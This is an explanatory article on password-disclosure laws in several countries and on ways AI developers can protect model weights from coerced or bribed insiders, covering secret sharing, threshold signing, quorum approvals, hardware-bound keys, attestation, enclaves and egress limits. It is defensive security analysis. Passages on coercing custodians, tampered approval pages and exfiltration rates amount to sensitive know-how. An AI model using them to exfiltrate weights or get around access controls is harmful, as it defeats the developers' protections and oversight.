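In *HKSAR Government strongly disapproves of misleading information and biased smear* (2026), a Hong Kong government spokesperson said that "under normal circumstances" officers must get a magistrate's warrant before searching a device, and can demand the password only once they have legal authority for the search. The spokesperson denied that police could stop people in the street at random and ask for their phones and passwords.

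Urania Chiu, a law lecturer in the UK who researches Hong Kong, called police powers to demand passwords under the city's national security law "grossly disproportionate" because officers could use them without a judge's approval (news report, reposted as *HK police can demand passwords under national security law*).

The government is right that officers need a legal basis before they demand a password, but Chiu is also right that no judge has to be involved. The power to demand a password depends on a power to search, which normally requires a warrant. However, according to the briefing for lawmakers, police can search without a warrant when getting one would not be reasonably practicable, and they can demand passwords in those cases too. China Daily (2026), in an article defending the rules, describes the power as belonging to officers with a warrant and to those ranked assistant commissioner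 or above.

Even with a warrant, the magistrate approves the search of the device and does not separately decide whether a particular person should have to unlock it. According to Chinascope's *Hong Kong Expands National Security Powers to Include Forced Device Decryption* (2026), a summary of a BBC Chinese report, legal commentators complain that the foreign laws the government cites as models have stricter safeguards, such as separate warrants for passwords. Eric Yan-ho Lai, a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that judges could offer much protection anyway, because the Chief Executive can override them by certifying that a matter concerns national security.

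The comparison with Britain only partly supports the critics, because a British superintendent can also approve some notices without a judge. But British officials need permission for the notice itself, must take specialist advice and must consider whether they could read the data another way. Hong Kong's rules require only that the password be necessary for the search.

### *Minteh v. France*

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 countries, including France and the UK. It first dealt directly with a key-disclosure law in May 2026.

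French police stopped Lamin Minteh in November 2017 for driving without a seatbelt. They found a phone, a block of cannabis resin and €6,680 in banknotes with traces of drugs on them, and a search of his home turned up three more phones. In custody, with no lawyer present, he refused to give the passcodes, even after an officer warned him that refusing was a further offence. The police gave up trying to open the phones. The French courts convicted him of drug offences and of withholding a decryption key and, after an appeal, sentenced him to a total of four years in prison.

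The French offence applies to anyone who knows the key to an encryption system that investigators suspect was used in a crime. It carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000, or five years and €450,000 if giving up the key could have prevented a serious offence or limited its consequences. France's highest criminal court has held that police must warn people that refusing may be an offence, and that a phone passcode counts as a key only if it decrypts data.

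In *Minteh v. France* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had coerced Minteh by threatening him with another prosecution when they demanded his phone passcodes. He lost because the European privilege against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will. The judges thought his complaint was about the data on the phones, since the police wanted the passcodes only to reach it. That data already existed, and the police had the phones and could have tried to unlock them with forensic tools.

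The court unanimously declared the case inadmissible. It held that the applicant's self-incrimination complaint was too weak to need a full judgment, though commentators have loosely described this as a finding of no violation. The court did not decide whether the law respects privacy, because he had not properly raised that point in the French courts.

The French officers had asked Minteh to tell them a passcode. Orin Kerr would let a suspect refuse that request, although he defends compelled unlocking. The European court therefore allowed more compulsion than Kerr would, and reached the opposite result from Utah's Supreme Court in *Valdez*.

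In *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Javier Escobar Veas argues that the judges overlooked the passcode's own value as evidence, since knowing it helps prove that a person controls the phone. He asks why making a suspect reveal a laptop password should be any different from making him say where he hid a murder weapon.

Escobar Veas also objects to the court's reliance on forensic tools, because nobody had shown that the tools would have worked on Minteh's phones and because the court's reasoning would leave people with less protection as police technology improved. His objection is even stronger for properly encrypted weights. If a random 256-bit key protects a seized disk, investigators have no realistic way to break in, so the court could not say that they had another way to get the data. It might still rule against the owner because the police already held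 the disk.

Anna Pivaty makes a more practical criticism in *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones*, published by Fair Trials, a legal charity that intervened in the case. The ruling gives courts little guidance for cases where a suspect claims to have forgotten a password or denies owning the device. Pivaty notes that the Dutch Supreme Court protects memorised passcodes but not fingerprints, and that *Minteh* does not rule out this distinction. European countries can therefore still protect suspects more than France does.

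An engineer who is only a witness would gain little even if the critics prevailed, because the European privilege applies to people who face criminal charges or can expect to. She could not rely on it to protect her employer's secrets.

### Australia and India

Hong Kong's government cites section 3LA of Australia's Crimes Act 1914 as one precedent. Under that section, police must get a magistrate's order to make a specified person give reasonable and necessary help in accessing data held on a computer or accessible from it. The section expressly covers system administrators and the computer owner's employees and contractors, provided they know enough about the computer, its network or its protection. Refusing carries up to five years in prison, or ten if the investigation concerns a serious offence.

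In India, section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the central government or a state government order the decryption of information for purposes that include national security and the investigation of any offence. A senior home affairs official normally approves the order, and a committee of other officials reviews it afterwards. Subscribers, service providers and anyone "in charge of" the computer, who could include an engineer who runs a cluster, must help. The maximum penalty for failing to help is seven years in prison and a fine.

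### China's National Intelligence Law

Foreign governments worry more about China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 than about most key-disclosure laws, although it does not mention passwords. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask the organisations and citizens concerned for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb translated here as "ask" can mean either "request" or "require".

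Read broadly, China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence officers order any Chinese citizen anywhere to help them, including an engineer at an American AI company. Article 7 makes no exception for citizens who live abroad, and another article lets the intelligence agencies operate outside China. The Pentagon has cited the law against Anthropic.

Some legal scholars read the articles more narrowly. They think article 7 is a general statement of civic duty, like many in Chinese legislation, and that "in accordance with law" means an agency needs a more specific legal power before it can compel anyone. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights. It sets no penalty for declining to help, although a person who obstructs intelligence work faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has used similar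 arguments to reassure foreign governments.

The narrower reading fits the wording better, but it would do little to protect an engineer whose parents live in China. She could not count on an independent court to enforce the limits, and officials could threaten her family instead. Someone with no ties to China has much less to fear from the same articles, even if the broad reading is correct.

### The laws compared

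| Law | Who can be ordered | What they must give | Judicial approval | Maximum penalty for refusing | Is an employee who is not a suspect covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2000 Act, Part III | Anyone who has the key | Readable data, or the key in limited cases | Often, but ministers and senior police can approve some notices | 2 years; 5 in national security and child abuse cases | Yes, but the notice normally goes to a senior officer of the company |
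| Hong Kong, 2026 rules | Suspects, owners, users, people with authorised access, anyone who knows the password | Password, decryption method or other necessary help | Normally a search warrant, but no separate approval for the demand | 1 year and HK$100,000 | Yes |
| France, Criminal Code, article 434-15-2 | Anyone who knows the key to a system suspected of use in a crime | The key, or its use to decrypt the data | A judicial authority, which can be a prosecutor | 3 years and €270,000; 5 years and €450,000 in aggravated cases | Yes |
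| Australia, section 3LA | Suspects, owners, users, employees, contractors and administrators with relevant knowledge | Information or help needed to reach the data | Magistrate's order | 5 years; 10 for serious offences | Yes, expressly |
| India, section 69 | Subscribers, service providers and people in charge of the computer | Access, decryption and technical help | None; a senior official approves | 7 years and a fine | Yes, if in charge of the computer |
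| China, National Intelligence Law | Organisations and citizens | Support, assistance and cooperation | None specified | None for simply declining; 15 days' detention or prosecution for obstruction | Yes, if a Chinese citizen; scholars dispute how far the duty is enforceable |

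## The case for splitting access so that no one person can give it away

Key-disclosure laws can apply to almost anyone who can open a system, even if they have done nothing wrong. People who favour splitting access argue that some engineer will eventually face an order, a threat or a bribe that she can't or won't resist, so one person's cooperation should never be enough to open the training systems or move the weights.

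RAND's estimates support this pessimism. Its experts gave a crime syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with extortion against an ordinary technology company, and gave the most capable states a chance of more than 80 percent. A state can jail people, but even a petty criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them. Attackers can also hide who they work for. An engineer who would never help a foreign intelligence service might help someone posing as a campaigner for open research.

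Splitting access also makes things easier for an engineer who receives a court order. If she holds only one share of a key, she can hand over everything she has without giving away the model.

### What RAND and the SL5 draft ask for

From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to security-sensitive code, with no way to bypass them, such as a "force submit" button or a route to the files that skips the approval tool. Each full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre, needs separate approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

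SL4 requires a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code people use to access the weights. Without this delay, an attacker who controlled several employees' laptops could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes dual authorisation, under which a system refuses certain commands until two authorised people approve them. Each developer chooses the commands, with emphasis on those that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances. The draft says this matters particularly because private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries.

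Developers can enforce the rule by splitting a key cryptographically or by using approval software. These methods protect against different threats. Key splitting is the older method and uses school algebra.

### Dividing a key into shares

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to share it. If four people each hold a quarter of a 256-bit key, three of them have only 64 bits left to guess, which a well-funded attacker could manage. And if one of the four loses their piece, the others may be locked out.

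*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about physical locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's threshold scheme splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. For example, suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three custodians, Alice, Bob and Carol, should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3.

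A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at the secret:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 11)

Each custodian gets one point on the line:

- Alice gets f(1) = 8.
- Bob gets f(2) = 11, which becomes 0.
- Carol gets f(3) = 14, which becomes 3.

Two points determine a line, so Alice and Bob can recover the secret by combining theirs. The line goes from 8 to 0 in one step, a change of −8, which is the same as +3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. They step back once from Alice's 8 to reach the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Bob and Carol, or Alice and Carol, would get the same answer.

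Alice on her own knows only that the line passes through 8 when x is 1. The slope would be 8 if the secret were 0, 3 if it were 5, and 9 if it were 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so Alice's share alone doesn't make any secret more likely than another, however much computing power an interrogator has.

To require three custodians, the dealer uses a curve with a squared term, which takes three points to determine. Each additional required custodian adds a term with the next higher power. A real scheme replaces 11 with a prime number larger than the key. Each share is still no longer than the key.

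Dealers can also replace the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new line through the same secret. An attacker who gets one share before the change and another after it can't combine them. Shamir recommended doing this often. It is especially useful when a custodian leaves, because the company can't be sure she has destroyed her share. However, if enough former custodians kept shares from the same old set, they could still combine them to recover the key.

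Shamir suggested giving senior people more shares, so that a company president with three could act alone when three were needed. That would be convenient for signing cheques, but it would again let one person give away access, which the scheme is supposed to prevent.

A split key is most vulnerable when the custodians combine their shares. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. He reasoned that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets between uses. But it holds the whole key during use, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy and then sign cheques without the executives.

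### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signing avoids this moment. The custodians' computers each do part of the calculation and never bring the shares together.

Alice and Carol, two of the three custodians, can combine their shares by multiplying Alice's 8 by 7 and Carol's 3 by 5. Modulo 11, the results are 1 and 4, which add up to the secret, 5. The multipliers depend only on which custodians take part, so each can do her own multiplication privately.

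In a Schnorr signature, a common type of digital signature, the signer computes:

one-time random number + challenge × secret key

The challenge is a number derived partly from the message. Suppose it is 2. Alice picks the random number 6 and sends 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. Carol picks 9 and sends 9 + 2 × 4 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The two parts add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11. Someone who held the whole key, 5, and used the combined random number, 6 + 9 = 15, or 4 modulo 11, would get the same result, because 4 + 2 × 5 is also 14. Alice and Carol have produced the signature without either of them, or anyone else, learning the key.

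A practical version needs very large numbers and protection against custodians who cheat. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one. The signers commit to their random numbers in the first round, and each sends part of the signature in the second.

An AI developer could use threshold signing to control which programs run near the weights. The SL5 draft allows only tested and cryptographically signed code in the protected areas that hold them. If the signing key were split among five custodians, an engineer under pressure could write a program that copies the weights out, but she couldn't run it without persuading or deceiving enough of the other custodians into signing it.

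Decryption keys are harder to handle this way, and standards are at an earlier stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites researchers to submit methods for threshold signing, encryption, decryption and key generation to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The results must be interchangeable with those of ordinary methods so that, for example, a server can check a threshold signature without any changes.

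They also set security requirements that suit situations where custodians are under pressure. Teams must prove that their schemes withstand participants who actively break the rules, and argue that they withstand an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt along the way, much as an investigator might question one custodian before deciding whom to approach next.

By October 2026, NIST had collected 60 preview write-ups, including one for FROST, but had not yet confirmed deadlines for the full submissions. It is gathering reference material and has not committed to a standard. A developer that split its decryption keys this way would be adopting methods that experts are still comparing.

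### Machines that wait for a quorum

The most familiar approach keeps the whole key in a machine that acts only when enough people approve. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, can require several people's smart cards before it signs or decrypts anything. Cluster software can hold a request to copy a checkpoint until a second person approves it.

If custodians approve individual operations instead of handing over shares of a key, they can see who wants to copy which file to which data centre, agree to that request and refuse the next one. A custodian who hands over a key share has no say in how others use the key once they have rebuilt it.

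The disadvantage of an approval rule is that an administrator who can change "three approvals" to "one approval" can bypass it alone, and so can anyone who puts pressure on that administrator. Shamir's scheme has no such setting. If a key is split into five shares and three are needed to recover it, one share isn't enough, however senior the person asking. Approval systems therefore also need a quorum for changes to the approval rules.

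Recovery routes can also let one person give access away. Most companies let a helpdesk or senior administrator restore access when someone loses a password, and an official could order that person to do it. At SL5, RAND would abolish these routes for keys to the weights, so data protected by a lost key could never be recovered. This would stop officials from using recovery to get around split access, but it would also make losing a share of a key much more serious.

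### The key at the root of the internet's address book

A small group of people has run a quorum system in public since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so computers can detect forged answers. Each signature depends on one higher up, and the chain ends at a single root key.

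ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the root key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. It normally uses the key four times a year, at scripted and witnessed meetings called key ceremonies, which it streams online.

Under the arrangement ICANN set up in 2010, each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community in various countries who do not work for ICANN. At least three must attend a ceremony. Each brings a physical key that opens a deposit box at the site. The box holds a smart card, and three cards activate the module. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and five of them would have to cooperate to restore the root key if both sites lost it.

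At each ceremony, the officers approve roughly three months of signatures for a second key, which another organisation uses to sign the internet's daily changes. A developer could separate routine work from major decisions in the same way. It couldn't gather three custodians each time a training job saves its progress, but it could gather them to export a model or change who has access.

Travel restrictions in April 2020 prevented the officers from attending. Some entrusted their box keys to ICANN staff, who ran the ceremony while the officers watched remotely. They also approved nine months of signatures so that the next ceremony could be postponed. This was sensible, but it temporarily put the cards within reach of a single organisation's employees.

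The smart cards also stay on ICANN's sites, so anyone in full control of a site could presumably drill open the boxes and take the cards without any officer's help. The officers make it difficult to misuse the key secretly, the main danger for a key that the whole world relies on. They would offer less protection against a government willing to seize the building openly.

### How many custodians should have to agree?

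A higher threshold makes a key harder to extract but also harder to use. Suppose a company has five custodians, each with a 10 percent chance of being forced to cooperate in a given year, independently of the others, and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when the company needs the key.

A three-of-five rule fails if three or more custodians are forced to cooperate. If each custodian independently has a 10 percent chance of being forced, the chance that three particular custodians are forced and the other two are not is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081 percent. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three are forced is 0.81 percent. Adding the chances that four or five are forced brings the total to about 0.9 percent.

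| Custodians needed | Chance that enough are forced | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If a single custodian held the only key, the risks of compulsion and lockout would each be 10 percent. Requiring three of five custodians reduces each risk to under 1 percent, which explains its appeal. Requiring all five almost eliminates the risk of compulsion but locks the company out 41 percent of the time.

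Shamir favoured a threshold of just over half the shares for keys that have to be both secret and recoverable. If reconstructing the key takes three of five shares, the company can lose two and still recover it, and an attacker who obtains two of the remaining three still cannot reconstruct it.

Even specialists can require too many key holders. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, needed all three trustees to decrypt the votes in its 2025 election. One lost his key, so nobody could read the result. The association reran the election and let any two of the three decrypt the votes.

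The results in the table also depend on each custodian being hard to coerce. Suppose an attacker could force any given custodian 70 percent of the time, which is plausible for a state that can imprison people or take hostages. A three-of-five rule would then fail 84 percent of the time, which is worse than trusting one person, because the attacker has five targets and needs only three. Requiring all five would reduce the failure rate to 17 percent. Against such an attacker, a company would need a high threshold and would have to accept the delays.

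### One court, five custodians

The assumption that custodians are independent is harder to defend. Five custodians who work for the same company in California are subject to the same courts, and a judge who is willing to order one of them to cooperate can probably order all five.

If the 10 percent risk comes entirely from one court that would either successfully compel all five custodians or leave them all alone, every rule in the table fails 10 percent of the time, just as a single custodian would. The higher thresholds still make the company more likely to lose access, but they add no protection against the court.

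British investigators can already serve notices on as many keyholders as they need, and a court in any country can order the company to instruct its staff to comply.

If a court orders all five custodians to act, the threshold affects how many must refuse to keep the key unavailable. One refusal is enough under a five-of-five rule, but a three-of-five rule requires at least three, and each custodian who refuses may face jail. It would be reckless for a company to rely on custodians refusing under either rule.

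Placing custodians in several countries makes it harder to compel enough of them to gain access. Suppose access requires three of five custodians, two of whom live in one country, two in another and one in a third, and each country has an independent 10 percent chance of compelling everyone within its reach. No country has three custodians, so the protection fails only if at least two countries act, which has a 2.8 percent chance of happening. That is much lower than the 10 percent chance if all five lived in one country, but about three times the chance if each custodian independently had a 10 percent chance of being compelled.

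Those calculations leave out several risks. Governments cooperate, and a custodian who travels may enter a country with harsher laws than at home. An employee abroad still takes instructions from headquarters, so a court with jurisdiction over the parent company may be able to compel her through it. ICANN avoids some of this by using volunteers it doesn't employ, but few AI companies would want outsiders to be able to block access to their most valuable asset.

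The location of the machines may matter more than the location of the people. If the weights and the equipment that decrypts them are all in Virginia, a custodian in Switzerland can withhold her approval, but she can't stop American officials from seizing the building. The hardware determines whether they can read what they find. When a lawful order is directed at the whole company, splitting access mostly ensures that the order reaches people with lawyers and the authority to contest it.

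### Collusion and careless approval

Splitting access forces a corrupt engineer to approach a colleague who might report her. An outside attacker likewise has to recruit or threaten several people before any of them raises the alarm. Two employees can still agree to steal something together. NIST's general guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating approval duties so that the same two people don't always work together. An approver from another team also helps, since a junior engineer may find it hard to refuse her own manager.

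Rubber-stamping is probably the more common failure. A person who receives dozens of routine requests a day soon stops reading them, so an engineer under threat can slip in a harmful one. Her colleague approves it in good faith, and the record shows two people taking part even though only she made a decision.

Honest and attentive approvers can be fooled too. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to approve a transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page used for approvals, so it showed an ordinary transfer while the approvers signed a different instruction. Adding more approvers would have made little difference, because they all relied on the same page.

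The best responses to these problems make approvals rarer and easier to check. If engineers can do ordinary research through tools that never release the weights, a request to copy them is unusual enough to deserve attention. Approvers should see the details on a separate device that the requester can't alter. RAND also proposes that security staff review sensitive actions before they run, and its 24-hour delay gives other people time to notice anything suspicious. These measures slow work down, so a company can't apply them to everything.

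### Emergencies

If a training cluster starts failing overnight, waiting for a second custodian may be expensive. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Many companies handle emergencies with a "break-glass" account, which lets one person bypass the normal rules and triggers an alert.

Someone coercing an engineer will tell her to use the emergency account. An attacker can also create the emergency. RAND warns that capable groups may deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting staff to relax security in the rush to restore it. At SL5, RAND would keep the security rules in force even during an outage.

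A more workable approach is to let one person on duty halt a job, disconnect a machine or suspend an account, but always require several people to export weights or grant new access. A threatened engineer could then still interrupt a training run. That might cost the company a great deal of money, but the company can restart a run, whereas it can't recall a copied model.

### Weights that are already decrypted

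The most serious technical objection is that splitting a storage key protects only stored weights. The chips that run the model hold a readable copy, often for months at a time. The custodians may have approved the job at the start, but copying the weights from a running machine doesn't require their further approval.

Threshold decryption doesn't solve this either. Even if the custodians' master key never exists in one place, the data key or weights it unlocks must exist somewhere in decrypted form for the job to run.

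RAND points out that many existing research tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, give users full access to the weights. At a company that relies on these tools, everyone who can run them has that access, even if the company has carefully divided the storage key among five custodians.

Supporters of splitting access can reply that the quorum should cover the ways to copy weights out of the running system as well as the stored files. Two people would have to approve any code that touches the weights, any new account with access to them and any large transfer. This would block many of the ways an ordinary engineer could take the weights. It would do much less to stop an administrator who controls the machine the system runs on, since she may be able to read its memory without submitting code or requesting a transfer. Stopping her would require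 hardware that hides its contents even from its operators, or a physical limit on how much data can leave the building.

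## The case for binding keys to hardware so that people hold nothing worth demanding

People who favour hardware protection would create every important key inside a chip that can use the key but has no command for releasing it. An engineer can't reveal a key she has never seen, so someone who ordered, threatened or bribed her could gain at most the use of a device. Supporters would also keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside chips whose memory even an administrator can't read, which would close the largest gap left by splitting access.

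The idea has wide support. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of work by importance, placing confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each endorsed confidential computing in some form.

### Logging in with a key that stays in its chip

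Most hardware-bound logins follow a set of open standards called FIDO2. One of them, WebAuthn, covers the messages between a website and a browser.

When an engineer registers a hardware key with her employer, its chip generates two matching numbers. The private key stays in the chip, and the public key goes to the company's identity service, which files it under her name. Each later login takes five steps:

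1. The service sends her browser a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to and passes both to the hardware key.
3. She touches the hardware key and enters its PIN, or presses a finger to its sensor. The device checks the PIN or print itself and doesn't send it to the company.
4. The chip signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
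5. The service uses the public key to check the signature.

A toy example shows how the service can check a signature without learning the private key. Alice and Carol's Schnorr signature used the private key 5, the random number 4 and the challenge 2, and came out as 3. The signer publishes the remainders when 2⁵ and 2⁴ are divided by 23, which are 9 (the public key) and 16. The service calculates 2³ = 8 from the signature. It then uses the published numbers and the challenge to calculate 16 × 9² = 1,296, which also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The results match, so the signer must have had the private key.

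With numbers this small, anyone could find the 5 by trying each power of 2 until one gave 9. Real keys are far too long for that. Most hardware keys use a related method based on elliptic curves, whose security also depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public key.

An eavesdropper who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next login has a new challenge. Luring the engineer to a fake login page doesn't work either, because the browser would pass the fake site's address to her chip, which has no private key for that address.

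Some logins that follow the same standards aren't bound to hardware. Phones and password managers often copy "passkeys" between a user's devices through a cloud account, so anyone who gets into that account may be able to load the private key onto a new device. A developer can avoid this by accepting only approved models of hardware key, many of which can prove their make with a manufacturer's signature when an employee registers them.

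### The device and its PIN

An officer who has an engineer's hardware key and its PIN can log in as her, unless the company also requires logins to come from a company laptop. FIDO2 devices lock after at most eight wrong PINs in a row, so guessing a good PIN is hopeless. The officer can still demand the PIN, which is legally much like demanding a phone passcode. If the device uses a fingerprint instead, she may have less legal protection, at least in California.

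Hardware binding limits what the officer gets, because access ends as soon as the company deletes the matching public key from its records. The engineer can also leave the device in an office safe when she travels, so that she can't log in abroad even under pressure. A bribed engineer can't sell a copy of the key. She has to lend the device or do the work herself, and both are riskier for her than selling a copy would be.

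### Sessions and certificates that expire

A strong login is little help if a thief can copy the session token that the laptop receives afterwards. A device-bound session fixes this by making the laptop prove repeatedly that it is the one that logged in. At login, a security chip in the laptop creates a new key pair, and the browser sends the public key to the server. The server then issues tokens that last only minutes, and the laptop has to sign a fresh challenge to get each new one. Google has developed a version of this for Chrome.

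Engineers often log in to a cluster from a command line rather than a browser. The company can issue certificates for these logins, which are signed statements that the holder of a particular private key may log in to particular machines until a stated time. If an engineer gets an eight-hour certificate at nine in the morning and border officers copy her laptop's disk at seven that evening, the certificate they copy expired two hours earlier. The matching private key was in the laptop's security chip and never on the disk.

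Automatic expiry is especially useful when the engineer can't warn her employer. A British notice may forbid her to tell its security team that she has disclosed anything, but the certificate still expires. Expiry helps less when officers have her laptop unlocked and connected, because they can use the live session until it ends. The company therefore has to keep sessions short and require the hardware key again before any sensitive action.

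Credentials used by programs also need to be bound to hardware. If a training job reads its password from a configuration file, anyone who can open the file can take the password, and such passwords often stay valid for years. The company can instead give each job a certificate that lasts a few hours and works only from the machine running that job.

### Releasing keys only to approved machines

Hardware protection for the weights starts with a master key, which a hardware security module creates and uses to encrypt, or "wrap", the data key.

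If the module unwrapped the data key for any authorised account, an engineer under pressure could ask for it. Attestation also makes access depend on what software the machine is running. As the machine starts up, its hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the software does. The hardware then signs the list of hashes and a fresh random number from the key service, using a key that its manufacturer built in. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old list.

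The key service checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of approved software. If they match, the module unwraps the data key and re-encrypts it with a public key that the machine's protected area has just generated. Only that area has the private key needed to decrypt it. Employees therefore never handle the unencrypted data key, and it never enters the machine's ordinary memory.

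Suppose someone forces an engineer to alter a training job so that it also saves a readable copy of the weights to her own folder. The altered program has a different hash, so the key service doesn't release the key, even though her login is genuine. An administrator who controls the host machine can delete the job or switch off the power but can't read what is in the protected area.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would extend this protection to the accelerators. Each accelerator would have a permanent identity key from the factory and would authenticate its neighbours before exchanging data with them. It would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and would encrypt its results before restoring that access. Accelerators would also encrypt the traffic between them, so a wiretap inside the data centre would capture only encrypted data.

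Developers have so far applied confidential computing mostly to deployed models. *AI Security Priorities* treats its use in training as future work, although training pipelines handle checkpoints, datasets and research methods that are just as sensitive. Chip makers have no common attestation format, so a company with several kinds of hardware has to build separate checks for each.

Attestation shifts control over access to the keys from the engineer who runs a program to whoever approves it. If one person can add a program to the approved list, that person becomes the one worth threatening. Hardware protection therefore needs a rule that several people must approve each addition to the list, and the hardware must enforce that rule so that no one can bypass it.

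### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft combines these measures in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Every system that reads the weights directly would have to be in one, whether it trains the model, runs it, fine-tunes it or studies its internals.

Thiergart and colleagues would require signed code there and also ban interactive coding environments, in which an engineer types an instruction and sees the result at once. The ban would remove the easiest way for a coerced engineer to view or copy the weights, but also the tools researchers use to inspect a model when a training run goes wrong. Researchers would instead have to write a program, get it signed, and wait for the output.

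Ordinary research would happen outside the enclaves. The draft provides for AI models that design and run their own experiments. It would let them run unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the network, with no access to the weights.

Each enclave would occupy a single building, with its machines in shielded racks because electronic equipment gives off radio signals that a spy can sometimes decode. No network cable would directly join two enclaves, so staff would carry models between them on encrypted drives. This may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres in the usual way, which the draft lists as an unresolved problem.

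Signing each program is also not quite enough, because an attacker who controls the host might run several approved operations in an unusual order and extract data that none of them would release alone. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Or developers could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks don't leak data, separately or together.

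### Secure weight modules

Even the best existing confidential computing systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a single tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computation on them. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. A user could send it a prompt and receive an answer, much as a hardware security module accepts a document and returns a signature.

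The hardware would hold the weights in memory that can be written only once. Prompts and answers would use a separate memory, and fixed connections would carry data between the two only in ways that don't release the weights. A second circuit would check for invalid operations. Because the design is so restricted, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it keeps the weights in. Such a proof is probably impractical for a normal processor with billions of transistors.

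No such device is on sale. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against top state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and a complete module is probably several years away. Its designers would also have to keep the loss of speed small, and a suggested target is under 10 percent.

A model's weights change at every step of a training run, so a module that stores them once can protect only the finished model. Engineers would still need another way to protect the training cluster and its checkpoints.

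A module also can't stop distillation, in which someone collects large numbers of a model's outputs and trains a second model to imitate it. The module could make this harder by returning less detail, such as only the few most likely next words instead of the probability of every possible word, but nobody has a general solution.

### A limit on how fast data can leave

Suppose all of these measures fail: the engineer's login is valid, a careless colleague has approved her program, and the hardware accepts it. An egress limit still slows her down, because it caps how much data can leave the enclave each second, no matter who requests it.

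Sending two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, takes about 185 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second. At one gigabit per second, a common office connection, it takes under four and a half hours.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights first shortens these times. A developer therefore has to set the cap with a wide margin.

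One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a team that wants answers, graphs and error messages from inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by processing results before they leave, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning and sending only its final answers.

The draft also calls for hardware to enforce the cap. An administrator can change a software setting from her desk, perhaps at gunpoint, but raising a physical limit means replacing equipment in a guarded room. The draft doesn't yet give a figure for the cap.

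The method assumes that a model is much larger than anything the enclave needs to send out. This holds for a training site but may not for a public service. A data centre that streams five words a second to each of a million people needs roughly 240 megabits per second, and a two-terabyte model could be copied out at that rate in under 19 hours. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer and get caught. One who hid the theft in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 77 days. Monitoring might detect the theft in that time, but a patient state might still succeed.

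A bandwidth cap on the enclave does not protect small secrets such as keys. At one megabit per second, a 256-bit key takes a fraction of a millisecond to send, and an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only that key to open it. The cap also does not apply to a drive that someone carries out, so the company has to control encrypted drives at least as strictly as the network.

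### Chips that still depend on their hosts

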